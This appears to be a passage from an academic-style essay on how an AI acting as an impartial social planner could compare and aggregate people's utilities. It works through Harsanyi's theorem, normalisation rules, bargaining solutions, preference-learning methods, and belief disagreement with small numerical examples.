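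Philosophers call preferences that cover who one is as well as what one gets "extended preferences". Greaves and Lederman use the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena may also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. Matthew Adler, who has used extended preferences to compare well-being, has asked what such a preference could mean, since Makena cannot possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman think the problem is less serious than it looks. We readily say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. He can't act on this preference, but a sick person who can do nothing to get well can still prefer to be well.

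The more damaging objection is that people's extended preferences differ. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's character and working conditions, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because he values the chance to contribute to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. If so, neither preference can establish whose life is going better.

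Harsanyi believed that such differences would disappear if we described people's lives fully enough. Preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and the same causes produce the same preferences in anyone. So a single function gives anyone's utility once we specify all the causes. Harsanyi took this function to represent extended preferences that everyone shares.

Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose your taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. Let *C* and *E* measure how much comfort and excitement you have, and let *t* be your age. Two formulas describe your preferences equally well at every age:

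*U* = (*t*/100)*C* + (1 − *t*/100)*E*

*V* = *C* + (100/*t* − 1)*E*

If *C* is 2 and *E* is 1, then between the ages of 20 and 50 *U* rises from 1.2 to 1.5, while *V* falls from 6 to 3. These changes don't show that you enjoy or dread getting older, because age determines your preferences in these formulas, but the formulas don't describe any preference about age. Harsanyi's universal function has the same limitation. It contains one ranking of lives for people with an academic's history and another for people with a financial adviser's, but no ranking that both must share.

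Greaves and Lederman also reject the claim that everyone has the same extended preferences, at least if being rational and well informed doesn't already include having the right values. Their paper *Aggregating extended preferences* shows that combining different people's extended preferences into a single ranking leads to a problem like Arrow's. It recommends rules that let the ranking of two lives depend on how people rank other lives as well.

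They also argue that any theory of this kind must have one of three unwelcome results. It may overrule people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many lives impossible to compare, or make the link between preferences and well-being depend on everything at once, with no firm starting point. Broome's example shows the second result. If we accept a comparison only when everyone's extended preferences agree, we cannot say whether the academic or the adviser is better off.

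Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, thinks we plainly can compare people's well-being, and that this refutes the view that all our knowledge of well-being comes from preferences. Greaves and Lederman advise people who believe that well-being consists in satisfied preferences to base their comparisons on something other than extended preferences. An AI that acted as the impartial observer would have the same difficulty, because its designers would have to decide whose extended preferences it should use, and different choices could lead to different weights.

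### Looking for a measure

Several of the methods for measuring well-being described earlier would also allow comparisons between people. One method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice and treats each as equally valuable for everyone. Suppose an increase in income takes Ann through 40 of these steps and Bob through 10. An AI using this method must conclude that the money does Ann four times as much good, even if the only difference between them is that she is better at telling similar feelings apart.

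Measuring neuron firing or hormone levels would put everyone on the same physical scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that the same physiological change may do different amounts of good in different circumstances. Better instruments would not answer this objection, because someone would still have to decide whether equal readings from two people mean equal well-being.

Health economists sometimes ask people to make trade-offs between patients. An AI could use the answers as a survey of moral opinion, but they are not independent evidence about well-being, because respondents are already saying what society should do.

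Broome doesn't regard this as a fault. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Nebel quotes Broome's view that "ethical judgements help to determine our metric of good". For Broome, saying that one benefit counts for more than another means that it would be better to bring it about. Nebel prefers to think that we have some independent way of comparing people. If Broome is right, an AI cannot first measure everyone's well-being and then work out what is best, because deciding what is best is part of the measurement.

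Sen suggested in 1970 that rough comparisons of utility might be enough. We can judge that the burning of Rome harmed the Romans more than it benefited Nero without knowing exactly how to weigh his utility against theirs. Sen used a range of sets of weights instead of a single set, and counted one option as better than another only if it had the higher weighted total for every set in the range.

In the dam example, building has the higher total as long as one valley home counts for less than 500 times as much as one city resident's cheaper electricity. If we are confident that the true ratio is between 50 and 200, the AI should build the dam. If we can only say that it is between 100 and 1,000, neither option is better. The AI must still choose one, and its ranking no longer satisfies the completeness axiom, so Harsanyi's original theorem doesn't apply to it.

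### A common unit

In 1957 the mathematician Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa wrote that we seem to lack any "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines try to supply one. In their simplest case, each extra unit of some good adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility, whatever else people have. A difference of 5 in utility then means the same for Ann as for Bob, because for each of them it equals the value of five more units of that good.

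The good doesn't have to be a physical one. Caradonna and Raines replace it with a family of transformations, *φ*ₜ, that turn one state of society into another. We can think of *φ*ₜ as adding *t* units of an imaginary good. Adding zero units changes nothing, and adding 2 and then 3 has the same effect as adding 5. The family is a unit for someone's utility function *u* if, for every state *x* and every feasible amount *t*,

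*u*(*φ*ₜ(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*.

On this definition, people's utilities are comparable if a single family of transformations is a unit for all of them. The transformations are an outside standard because we can describe them without mentioning anyone's preferences.

Some sets of utilities have no common unit. This happens if two people have the same preferences but we write one person's utility as the square of the other's. It also happens if, in some state, no change would please everybody. Caradonna and Raines show that a common unit, when it exists, leads to utilitarianism. Suppose a planner uses only the comparisons that the unit allows, follows the Pareto principle, treats people alike, and ranks any two options only by people's utilities for those two. The planner must then maximise the unweighted sum of utilities.

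Caradonna and Raines's definition also rules out some measures that economists use. In one of their examples, two taxes raise the same revenue from three households. Measured in a common unit, the households lose a total of 0.65 under the first tax and 0.88 under the second, so the first is better. Economists often measure utility by the money a household would need at fixed prices to be equally well off. By that measure, the total losses are 1.55 and 1.31, and the second tax looks better. Caradonna and Raines show that these money measures have no common unit, so on their account they can't meaningfully be added.

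For lotteries over sums of money, two basic kinds of transformation can provide a unit:

- Shifting a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others. This leads to a weighted sum of vNM utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If the shift is from the worst prize to the best, the result is relative utilitarianism, which puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Raising the probabilities of all prizes except the worst by the same proportion. This leads to the Nash welfare function, which multiplies people's utilities together after setting the worst prize to 0. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms.

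Caradonna and Raines prove that when a society's preferences are varied enough, the only other common units are combinations of these two kinds. Enough variety requires at least as many suitably different people as prizes. One such combination adds terms of the form log(*u* + *k*), where *k* is a positive constant. Most other ways of rescaling people's utilities, such as taking square roots, leave them without a common unit. This gives Harsanyi a partial reply to the complaint that his choice of vNM utilities was arbitrary.

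The rules that remain can still disagree. Suppose an AI has to invest on behalf of Karin, who is cautious, and Leo, who is bold. Both give £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1, but Karin gives £50 a utility of 0.8 and Leo gives it only 0.3. The AI can choose a safe plan that pays them £50 each, or a gamble that has a 52% chance of paying them £100 each and otherwise pays them nothing.

| Change that counts as equally valuable to Karin and Leo | Safe plan | Gamble | AI's choice |
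|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting 1% of probability from £0 to £100 | 1.10 | 1.04 | Safe plan |
| Shifting 1% of probability from £0 to £50 | 2.00 | 2.38 | Gamble |
| Shifting 1% of probability from £50 to £100 | 4.43 | 3.34 | Safe plan |
| Raising all probabilities except that of £0 by 1% of their value | 0.24 | 0.27 | Gamble |

The scores are sums in the first three rows and products in the last, so they can be compared only within a row. In the second row, we divide Karin's utilities by 0.8 and Leo's by 0.3 so that the step from £0 to £50 is worth 1 to each of them. This enlarges Leo's scale more than Karin's, so the AI takes the gamble he prefers. In the third row, we make the step from £50 to £100 worth 1 to each of them, which enlarges Karin's scale more than Leo's.

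Harsanyi's premises would exclude the last row, because adding logarithms of expected utilities violates the independence axiom, just as adding their square roots does. An AI that must obey the expected utility axioms can therefore use only the fixed shifts of probability. But many shifts are possible, and the first three rows show that they can lead to different choices.

Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations, and they don't claim that their comparable utilities measure what people actually feel. A common unit shows that an AI can consistently treat some change as equally valuable to everyone, but not that the change really is. The Brahmin in Robbins's story could accept the mathematics and still insist that an extra 1% chance of the best prize does him ten times as much good as it does anyone else.

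## Which common scale should the AI use?

Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights, so the designers of an AI sovereign also need a normalisation. This is a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each person's utility so that the AI can add utilities across people. Several such rules sound fair, but they give different results even in a small case.

Suppose an AI has to decide about a clinic on behalf of two people, P and Q. At present there is no clinic. Q takes a bus to a distant hospital, and P never uses the bus. Their vNM utilities are:

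| Option | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A: clinic near P, bus keeps running | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: clinic near Q | 0 | 1 |
| C: no clinic, bus keeps running | 0 | 0.1 |
| D: clinic near P, bus cancelled | 1 | 0 |

A is as good as D for P and better for Q, and B is as good as C for P and better for Q. The Pareto principle therefore rules out C and D, leaving A, B and lotteries between them. A scores P's weight plus a tenth of Q's, while B scores Q's weight. So the AI picks A if P's weight is more than 0.9 times Q's and B if it is less. At exactly 0.9 times, the two tie.

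### Stretching every scale from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 before adding. If person *i* has utility *uᵢ*(*x*) for option *x*, the rescaled number is

(*uᵢ*(*x*) − min *uᵢ*) / (max *uᵢ* − min *uᵢ*).

P's and Q's utilities already run from 0 to 1 over these four options, so the AI compares 1.1 for A with 1.0 for B and picks A.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule from axioms in 1999. Peitler and Schlag note that this result doesn't cover groups in which two people have identical or opposite preferences, as some people in any large population will. Peitler and Schlag's own derivation starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds the requirement that it make no difference who holds which preferences. The main step compares options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else, such as D for P and B for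 Q in the clinic example. An impartial AI has no reason to favour either option, so it must be indifferent between them, which gives P and Q equal weight on the 0–1 scale. A then beats B because A is slightly better for Q than D is.

This leaves open whether the options on the menu or all possible alternatives set the ends of the scale. Peitler and Schlag prove a theorem for each choice, and both theorems assume at least 2*n* + 4 possible alternatives for *n* people. The AI has to scale by the menu if it must ignore what people think of options that aren't on it. It has to scale by all possible alternatives if its ranking of two options must stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

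The two versions come apart if the bus company refuses to cancel the bus, which takes D off the menu. Q's worst remaining option has a utility of 0.1, so an AI that scales by the menu resets that to 0:

| Option | P | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are now tied, although D was never going to win and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. An AI that scales by all possible alternatives still counts D, so it still picks A.

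With only two options, scaling by the menu amounts to a majority vote, because everyone who has a preference gives one option 1 and the other 0. An AI that compared Arrow's three options two at a time would therefore cycle through disarmament, cold war and hot war again. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every rule that rescales utilities for each decision, using statistics such as their range or variance, can produce such cycles.

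A majority vote also ignores how much each person has at stake. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce, in which four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but a fifth child would die. If the scale covers only these two options, the extra toys win by four to one. If it also covers outcomes in which each of the other four dies, one more toy counts for almost nothing, and the AI saves the fifth child.

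Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling by the menu for bargaining, where people want a fair share of what they can achieve. For public policy, they recommend scaling by all possible alternatives, because governments often decide on one policy at a time and should be consistent. They warn that a planner able to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

The second version still requires someone to say what is possible. In another of their examples, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If the law allows separate prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. Otherwise everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus is the amount by which the goods are worth more to buyers than they pay:

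| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total | Students, 0–1 | Adults, 0–1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The single price is better when surplus is measured in money, but separate prices are better on the 0–1 scale. A score of 1 on that scale is the surplus each group would get if the goods were free, since they cost nothing to make in this example. If we treated any price below $30 for adults as impossible, their surplus would count as 1 under the single price and 0.77 under separate prices. The single price would then score higher overall, 1.06 to 1.02.

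### Wishes that nobody can fulfil

Scaling by all possible alternatives can also penalise people for wishes that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose an odd number of stars in the Milky Way would add 0.12 to P's utility. The AI can't change the number of stars, but P's scale now runs from 0 to 1.12, so the clinic is worth only 1/1.12, or 0.89, after rescaling. A then scores 0.99 and loses to B.

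A stronger wish would reduce P's influence further. If P cared nine times as much about the stars as about the clinic, the clinic would be worth 0.1 after rescaling, and P would have a tenth of Q's say over it. Under this rule, a parent who would give almost anything to have a dead child back would likewise have very little say over clinics, schools or anything else the AI can change. The designers could leave out wishes that nobody can fulfil, but they would then be scaling by what is feasible, and the AI's choices could again change whenever an option became unavailable.

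Some preferences have no upper limit. If someone values every rescued cat as much as the one before, no outcome is best for them. Designers could cap the number of cats, but one cat would be worth 0.001 with a cap of a thousand and 0.000001 with a cap of a million. If they raised the cap as new technology made more rescues possible, the cat lover's influence over everything else would shrink.

One way to avoid extreme outcomes is to calibrate everyone's scale on something ordinary. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a reader suggests treating $1 as equally valuable on every scale, or using a broad basket of resources in case someone doesn't care about money. The reader later noticed a flaw in this rule. If each further dollar matters less than the one before, those who have received little gain more from the next dollar, so the rule shrinks their scale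 to make that dollar count the same as everyone else's. They then receive even less, and in the limit nothing. Applied to people, the rule gives the poor less weight because they need money more.

### An equal say for everyone

0–1 scaling depends only on a person's best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors object that this gives too much influence to anyone who sorts all options into two groups. They mainly discuss a person unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for an AI that serves several people. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is always wrong. On the 0–1 scale, one lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. So Sophie may not lie to a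 murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory falls to 0.000001%.

P also sorts options into two groups, those with a clinic nearby and those without. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the options typically lie from that person's average:

*σᵢ* = √(average of (*uᵢ*(*x*) − mean *uᵢ*)²).

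P's average over the four options is 0.5 and every option is 0.5 away from it, so *σ* is 0.5. Q's average is 0.3, and the options are 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 away from it, which gives a *σ* of 0.41. After the division, A scores 2.25 and B scores 2.46, so the AI picks B. P's weight is now 0.81 times Q's.

They defend this rule with what they call the principle of equal say. Someone who rates all options the same has no influence on the decision, however much weight they get. We can therefore measure a person's influence by the distance between their list of utilities and the nearest list in which every entry is the same. If we treat the entries as coordinates and measure in a straight line, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities.

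This argument depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences between the two lists, we have to equalise the average distance from the median option instead. If we count only the largest difference, we get 0–1 scaling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, and offer a second argument based on voting power. If we give one person slightly more weight without knowing what the others want, equal variance is the only rule on which that person's expected benefit, measured on the rule's own scale, doesn't depend on who they are. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and ignore how much the person cares, we have to equalise the average difference between two options. The authors prefer variance because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument.

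Proponents of equal say disagree about whether it is any evidence of how moral theories really compare. Between people, I think it is best understood as a principle of fairness. It is a reason to let P and Q influence the AI equally, but it doesn't show that a clinic would do Q more good than P.

Equal variance also requires a list of options and a decision about how much each one counts. Suppose the planners find a second site on Q's street, and both people consider it exactly as good as the first. With five options, P's standard deviation is 0.49 and Q's is 0.46. A now scores 2.26 and B scores 2.18, so B, which won before its copy was added, loses to A. Designers could let the two sites share the weight of one, but they would then have to judge which options are copies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight options by their "fundamental prior" probability, the probability the decision-maker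 gives them before seeing any evidence. For a sovereign, the designers would largely determine these probabilities.

Armstrong worries more about irrelevant information. Suppose P has something at stake only if it rains tomorrow, Q has something at stake only if it stays dry, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. The AI chooses a policy that covers both cases. Now suppose that, if it rains, the AI will also learn whether a distant star looks redder or bluer than expected. Nobody cares about the star, but a policy can now specify a separate choice for each colour. In a policy picked at random, good and bad choices for P partly cancel out. The variance of P's expected utility halves, so P's weight rises by 41%. The range stays the same, so 0–1 scaling doesn't have this problem.

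### What people would pay for control

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong puts several of these rules into one framework. He imagines two ways of making a decision and asks how much utility each person would give up elsewhere to switch from one to the other. The rule then treats everyone's maximum payment as equal. These are the results for P and Q, with the four options counting equally and C as the fallback:

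| The switch people pay for | P pays | Q pays | P's weight ÷ Q's | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an enemy's control to their own | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | A |
| From a random choice to their own | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 | A |
| From an enemy's control to a random choice | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | B |
| From the worse of two random options to the better | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |
| From the fallback to their own choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | Tie |

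The top row is 0–1 scaling. Equal variance doesn't fit the framework, because it depends on the squares of utilities.

Armstrong finds scaling by the switch from a random choice to the agent's own choice most appealing, because improving on a random outcome is what an agent does. He doubts that the enemy's choice should matter, since a rule that depends on the worst case may encourage extortion. But 0–1 scaling did best in his comparison of formal properties. It is unaffected by copies and irrelevant information, and it gives equal weight to two people with exactly opposite preferences.

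Rules that compare a random choice with only the best or only the worst option lack that symmetry. Q has one very good option and three poor ones. Someone with the reverse preferences would have one terrible option and three good ones, and would gain 0.3 from replacing a random choice with their own, while Q would gain 0.7. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject these rules because they see no reason to give the two people different weights. In 1970, Amartya Sen had proposed a rule equivalent to the one in the table's third row, to show that 0–1 scaling was not the only rule that looked fair.

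According to Armstrong, every rule of this kind sometimes rewards lying. Under 0–1 scaling, for example, Q could claim that the bus is worthless. A and B would then score 1.0 each, turning Q's loss into a tie. Calculation is also difficult, because an AI cannot list every policy open to a government and find the best and worst for each citizen. One of Armstrong's readers points out that the AI could estimate a variance from a random sample of policies, whereas a sample may miss the extremes that 0–1 scaling needs.

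### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory avoids the need for a common scale by measuring gains from a fallback, the outcome if people fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies people's gains and picks the outcome with the highest product:

(*u*ₚ − *d*ₚ) × (*u*_Q − *d*_Q),

where *d*ₚ and *d*_Q are P's and Q's utilities for the fallback. If we double all of Q's numbers, every product doubles and the choice stays the same.

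Let the fallback be C, the present situation. D would leave Q worse off than C, so Q would never agree to it.

| Choice | P's gain | Q's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

The coin flip has the highest product of gains of any lottery between A and B. Near this outcome, raising P's gain by 1% and lowering Q's by 1% leaves the product almost unchanged, so the implied weight on each person's utility is 1 divided by their gain. That is 1/0.5, or 2, for P and 1/0.45, or about 2.22, for Q. The ratio of P's weight to Q's is 0.9, exactly where A and B tie. An AI programmed with these weights would be indifferent between A, B and every lottery between them, so it would have no reason to prefer the coin flip. Peitler and Schlag prove more generally that no ranking that obeys the expected utility axioms always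 leads to Nash's choices.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, looks for the best outcome that gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had. P could gain at most 1 and Q at most 0.9, so a coin flip gives each of them half, and this rule also selects it. The two rules part ways if we add option E, a smaller clinic between the two homes, worth 0.8 to P and 0.64 to Q. Peitler and Schlag's own bargaining rule, included here for comparison, adds up the fractions:

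| Rule | Choice when E is available | P's weight ÷ Q's |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | E | 0.68 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5/6 chance of E, 1/6 chance of B | 0.45 |
| Sum of the fractions | E | 0.90 |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, adding one option halved P's relative weight. The rule also applies only to two people, as Peitler and Schlag describe it, so it would not cover any population an AI sovereign might govern.

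Both classic solutions depend heavily on the fallback, which in ordinary bargaining is whatever happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose P has friends on the local council, and without an agreement there is an even chance of C or D. Nash's rule then gives A a probability of 78% instead of 50%. An AI sovereign decides what happens even when the parties fail to agree, so its designers would have to choose the fallback. If they chose the present situation, the AI would protect those who are already doing well.

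### Weights that change with people's preferences

All these rules let the weights depend on people's utilities. Sen argued in 1986 that utilitarian weights must not depend on them. He added that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it covers only one set of utility functions at a time. An AI could give P and Q equal weight today, and ten times as much weight to Q tomorrow because Q has started to dislike buses. It would satisfy Harsanyi's conditions on both days. D'Aspremont and Mongin accept that a formula with such weights isn't utilitarian.

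Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers Sen with a version of the theorem that covers all possible preferences. Economists call a complete list of everyone's utility functions a profile, and Mongin's AI must have a ranking ready for every profile. There are three main conditions:

1. Each ranking obeys the expected utility axioms.
2. The AI is indifferent whenever everyone is.
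3. If two profiles contain the same utility numbers for options *x* and *y*, the AI ranks *x* and *y* the same way in both.

If the lotteries are built from at least three outcomes, the AI must use the same weights for every profile, and these weights are unique up to a common factor. As with a single profile, strong Pareto makes the weights positive and an anonymity condition makes them equal.

In the proof, the second and third conditions together imply that only the utility numbers matter. If A gives P and Q utilities of 1 and 0.1 in one profile, and a new library gives them the same utilities in another, the AI must treat A and the library alike. It therefore has a single ranking of all possible lists of utilities. That ranking obeys the expected utility axioms, so it must follow a weighted sum of the utilities, with the same weights in every profile.

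0–1 scaling violates the third condition. Suppose Q decides that losing the bus wouldn't matter, so D rises from 0 to 0.1. Q's numbers for A and B don't change, but the bottom of Q's scale is now 0.1, and the AI goes from preferring A to being indifferent between A and B.

This doesn't yet show that 0–1 scaling is a mistake, because the third condition makes sense only if the numbers already have a common unit. Mongin also examines the case without a common unit, where he requires that the AI's ranking stay the same when we multiply any one person's utilities by a positive number. Together with strong Pareto and the third condition, this requirement leads to a dictatorship. With equal weights, multiplying Q's numbers by ten would reverse the AI's choice between A and B, just as multiplying Bob's did in the drums example. An AI that must ignore such changes cannot trade P's utility against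 Q's, so it has to side with the same person whenever they disagree.

If designers can find a common unit of utility, they can use fixed weights, although a person with enormous utilities could then dominate the sum. If they can't, the AI's choice between A and B has to depend on what people think of other options, as it does under every normalisation described above.

Mongin also rejects a quick argument that 0–1 scaling follows from Harsanyi's theorem. As in the fruit example, we can always rescale people's utilities until the weights disappear, but Harsanyi's axioms give no reason to treat the rescaled units as equally important. Anyone who favours 0–1 scaling needs a further argument, such as Peitler and Schlag's.

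### The scale in today's training methods

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the rule implicit in training on human feedback. The reward model is usually a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and predicts people's choices between two answers from the difference in their scores. With unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score, training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The two rankings match because the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher win rate.

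Suppose P and Q compare the four clinic options in pairs and always pick the one they prefer, with ties counting as half a win. A wins 67% of its comparisons, B 58%, D 42% and C 33%, so a model trained on their choices would rank A first. If we remove D, A and B tie at 63%, as they did under 0–1 scaling. But the Borda count ignores strength of preference. If the bus were worth 0.9 to Q instead of 0.1, A's total value would be much higher, but its Borda score would be the same.

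Real people sometimes pick the answer they like less, especially when they hardly care, so how often they do so carries some information about how strong their preferences are. Halpern and colleagues explain that this information isn't enough to identify the answer with the highest total utility. Suppose two people prefer the first of two answers by 1 unit each, and a third prefers the second answer by 3.2. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each answer is chosen half the time, just as it would be if all three were indifferent, even though the second answer's total utility is higher by 1.2.

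Like the Borda count, training is also sensitive to near-copies. A language model can produce many paraphrases of one answer, and adding them to the comparisons can change the scores of other answers. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which requires a measure of similarity. A more basic failure can occur when the reward model has to score answers by a limited set of shared features. It can then rank an answer above one that everyone prefers, which violates the Pareto principle.

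*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) tries to do without utility scales by measuring what share of all possible policies a person likes less than a given one. It uses this measure to apply voting rules to AI policies, including a rule that lets any group veto a share of the policies in proportion to its size. An AI using these methods never has to compare P's units with Q's, but it discards the information about strength of preference that vNM utilities contain.

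Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the basis of several recent training methods, uses people's comparisons directly, without a reward score. It looks for a policy whose answers do at least as well as any other policy's when people compare the two. If majority preferences form a cycle, the AI mixes several answers instead of picking one. For P and Q, every lottery between A and B qualifies, because A and B each get one vote.

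Halpern and colleagues also report how much total utility such methods can lose. They divide the highest possible total by the total that the trained model achieves. The results depend on *η*, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. When *η* is large, the ratio in the worst case is at least about *η* for standard training without its usual penalty for straying from the original model, but only about *η*/2 for Nash learning. No other method that uses just one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio lower than Nash learning's. The calculation assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale.

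## What if people disagree about the facts?

In Harsanyi's theorem, the probabilities are given as part of each prospect. If a coin toss decides between a banana and a coconut, everyone puts the chance of each at one half, so people can differ only in how much they like the fruit. An AI sovereign would rarely face options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The valley's residents may think the dam has a one in ten chance of bursting, while the city's residents put it at one in a thousand. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that people who share the same goals often disagree about how to reach them.

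Economists usually handle such cases with a theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage described an option by listing its outcome in each possible state of the world, such as "the dam holds" and "the dam bursts", without stating any probabilities. He proved that if someone's preferences among such options meet seven conditions, they choose as if they gave each state a probability and each outcome a utility, and maximised expected utility. One of his conditions, the sure-thing principle, resembles the independence axiom. Another, state independence, requires that a person rank outcomes the same way whichever state occurs.

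### When both beliefs and tastes differ

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't carry over to Savage's theory, as Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved. Mongin and Pivato give a version for two people with four conditions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy Savage's conditions.
2. The AI's ranking satisfies them too.
3. The AI follows the Pareto principle.
4. The two people rank at least one pair of options the same way.

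If the two people differ in both their tastes and the probabilities they assign, no ranking can satisfy all these conditions. Replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto makes a ranking possible, but it must match one person's preferences and give the other's no weight.

Mongin's results for larger groups also require that no one's utility function is a weighted combination of other people's, or that no one's set of probabilities is. Without this condition, there may be solutions that don't make anyone a dictator.

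A small example shows where the conflict comes from. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of a wet year, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Suppose an AI simply adds up their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. An outcome then contributes these amounts to the AI's score:

| State | Contribution of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Wet year | 0.8 × Ann's utility + 0.2 × Bob's utility |
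| Dry year | 0.2 × Ann's utility + 0.8 × Bob's utility |

The AI gives Ann four times Bob's weight in a wet year and Bob four times Ann's in a dry one. If it has one bicycle to give away, it will plan to give it to Ann in a wet year and to Bob in a dry one, even if the weather makes no difference to how much either of them would enjoy it. This violates state independence. To avoid this, the two rows must give the same ranking of outcomes, which requires Ann and Bob to have the same probabilities or the same tastes, or one of them to have no weight. If they have the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they have the same tastes, the AI's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, a method called linear pooling.

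Mongin and Pivato explain that giving up the sure-thing principle doesn't remove the conflict as long as the AI prefers any option that has a better outcome in every state. Giving up state independence removes it, but then the AI's preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities, so we can't infer its beliefs from its choices.

### Betting on a cake

Critch and Russell accept weights that depend on events. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They must agree on the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

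If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both therefore prefer the second policy.

A robot that uses fixed weights after looking at the cake can't carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Giving everything to Alice scores 30*r*, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting the cake scores 20. The colour doesn't appear in any of these scores, so the robot makes the same choice for a red cake as for a green one:

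| Alice's weight | Robot's choice | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Split | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could let the colour decide between them. But Alice would never get more than half the cake, so she could expect at most 20. If her weight is 2/3, Bob could likewise expect at most 20. No fixed weights give both of them 27.

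Critch and Russell's theorem describes how the weights must change. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights *w*_A and *w*_B, the robot always chooses the action that maximises

*w*_A × *P*_A(observations) × *E*_A(*U*_A) + *w*_B × *P*_B(observations) × *E*_B(*U*_B).

Here *P*_A(observations) is the probability Alice originally assigned to everything the robot has seen so far, given the robot's actions. *E*_A(*U*_A) is the utility Alice would expect from the action, using her beliefs updated on those observations. Bob's terms are defined the same way.

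Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. A red cake changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, which is more than two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure of their prediction, the winner would have had 60% of the weight and the robot would have split the cake. That would have suited them both, since a 60% chance of a whole cake is worth only 18.

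The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability *w*_A. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. A robot that doesn't know how the coin landed would value each policy at the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob expect from it. By the supporting hyperplane result, each Pareto-optimal policy is therefore the best policy for such a robot for some value of *w*_A. When this robot sees a red cake, Bayes' rule (the rule for revising probabilities given evidence) makes heads nine times as likely as tails. The changing weights in the theorem are these revised probabilities, apart from a common factor.

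If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. This is equivalent to using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

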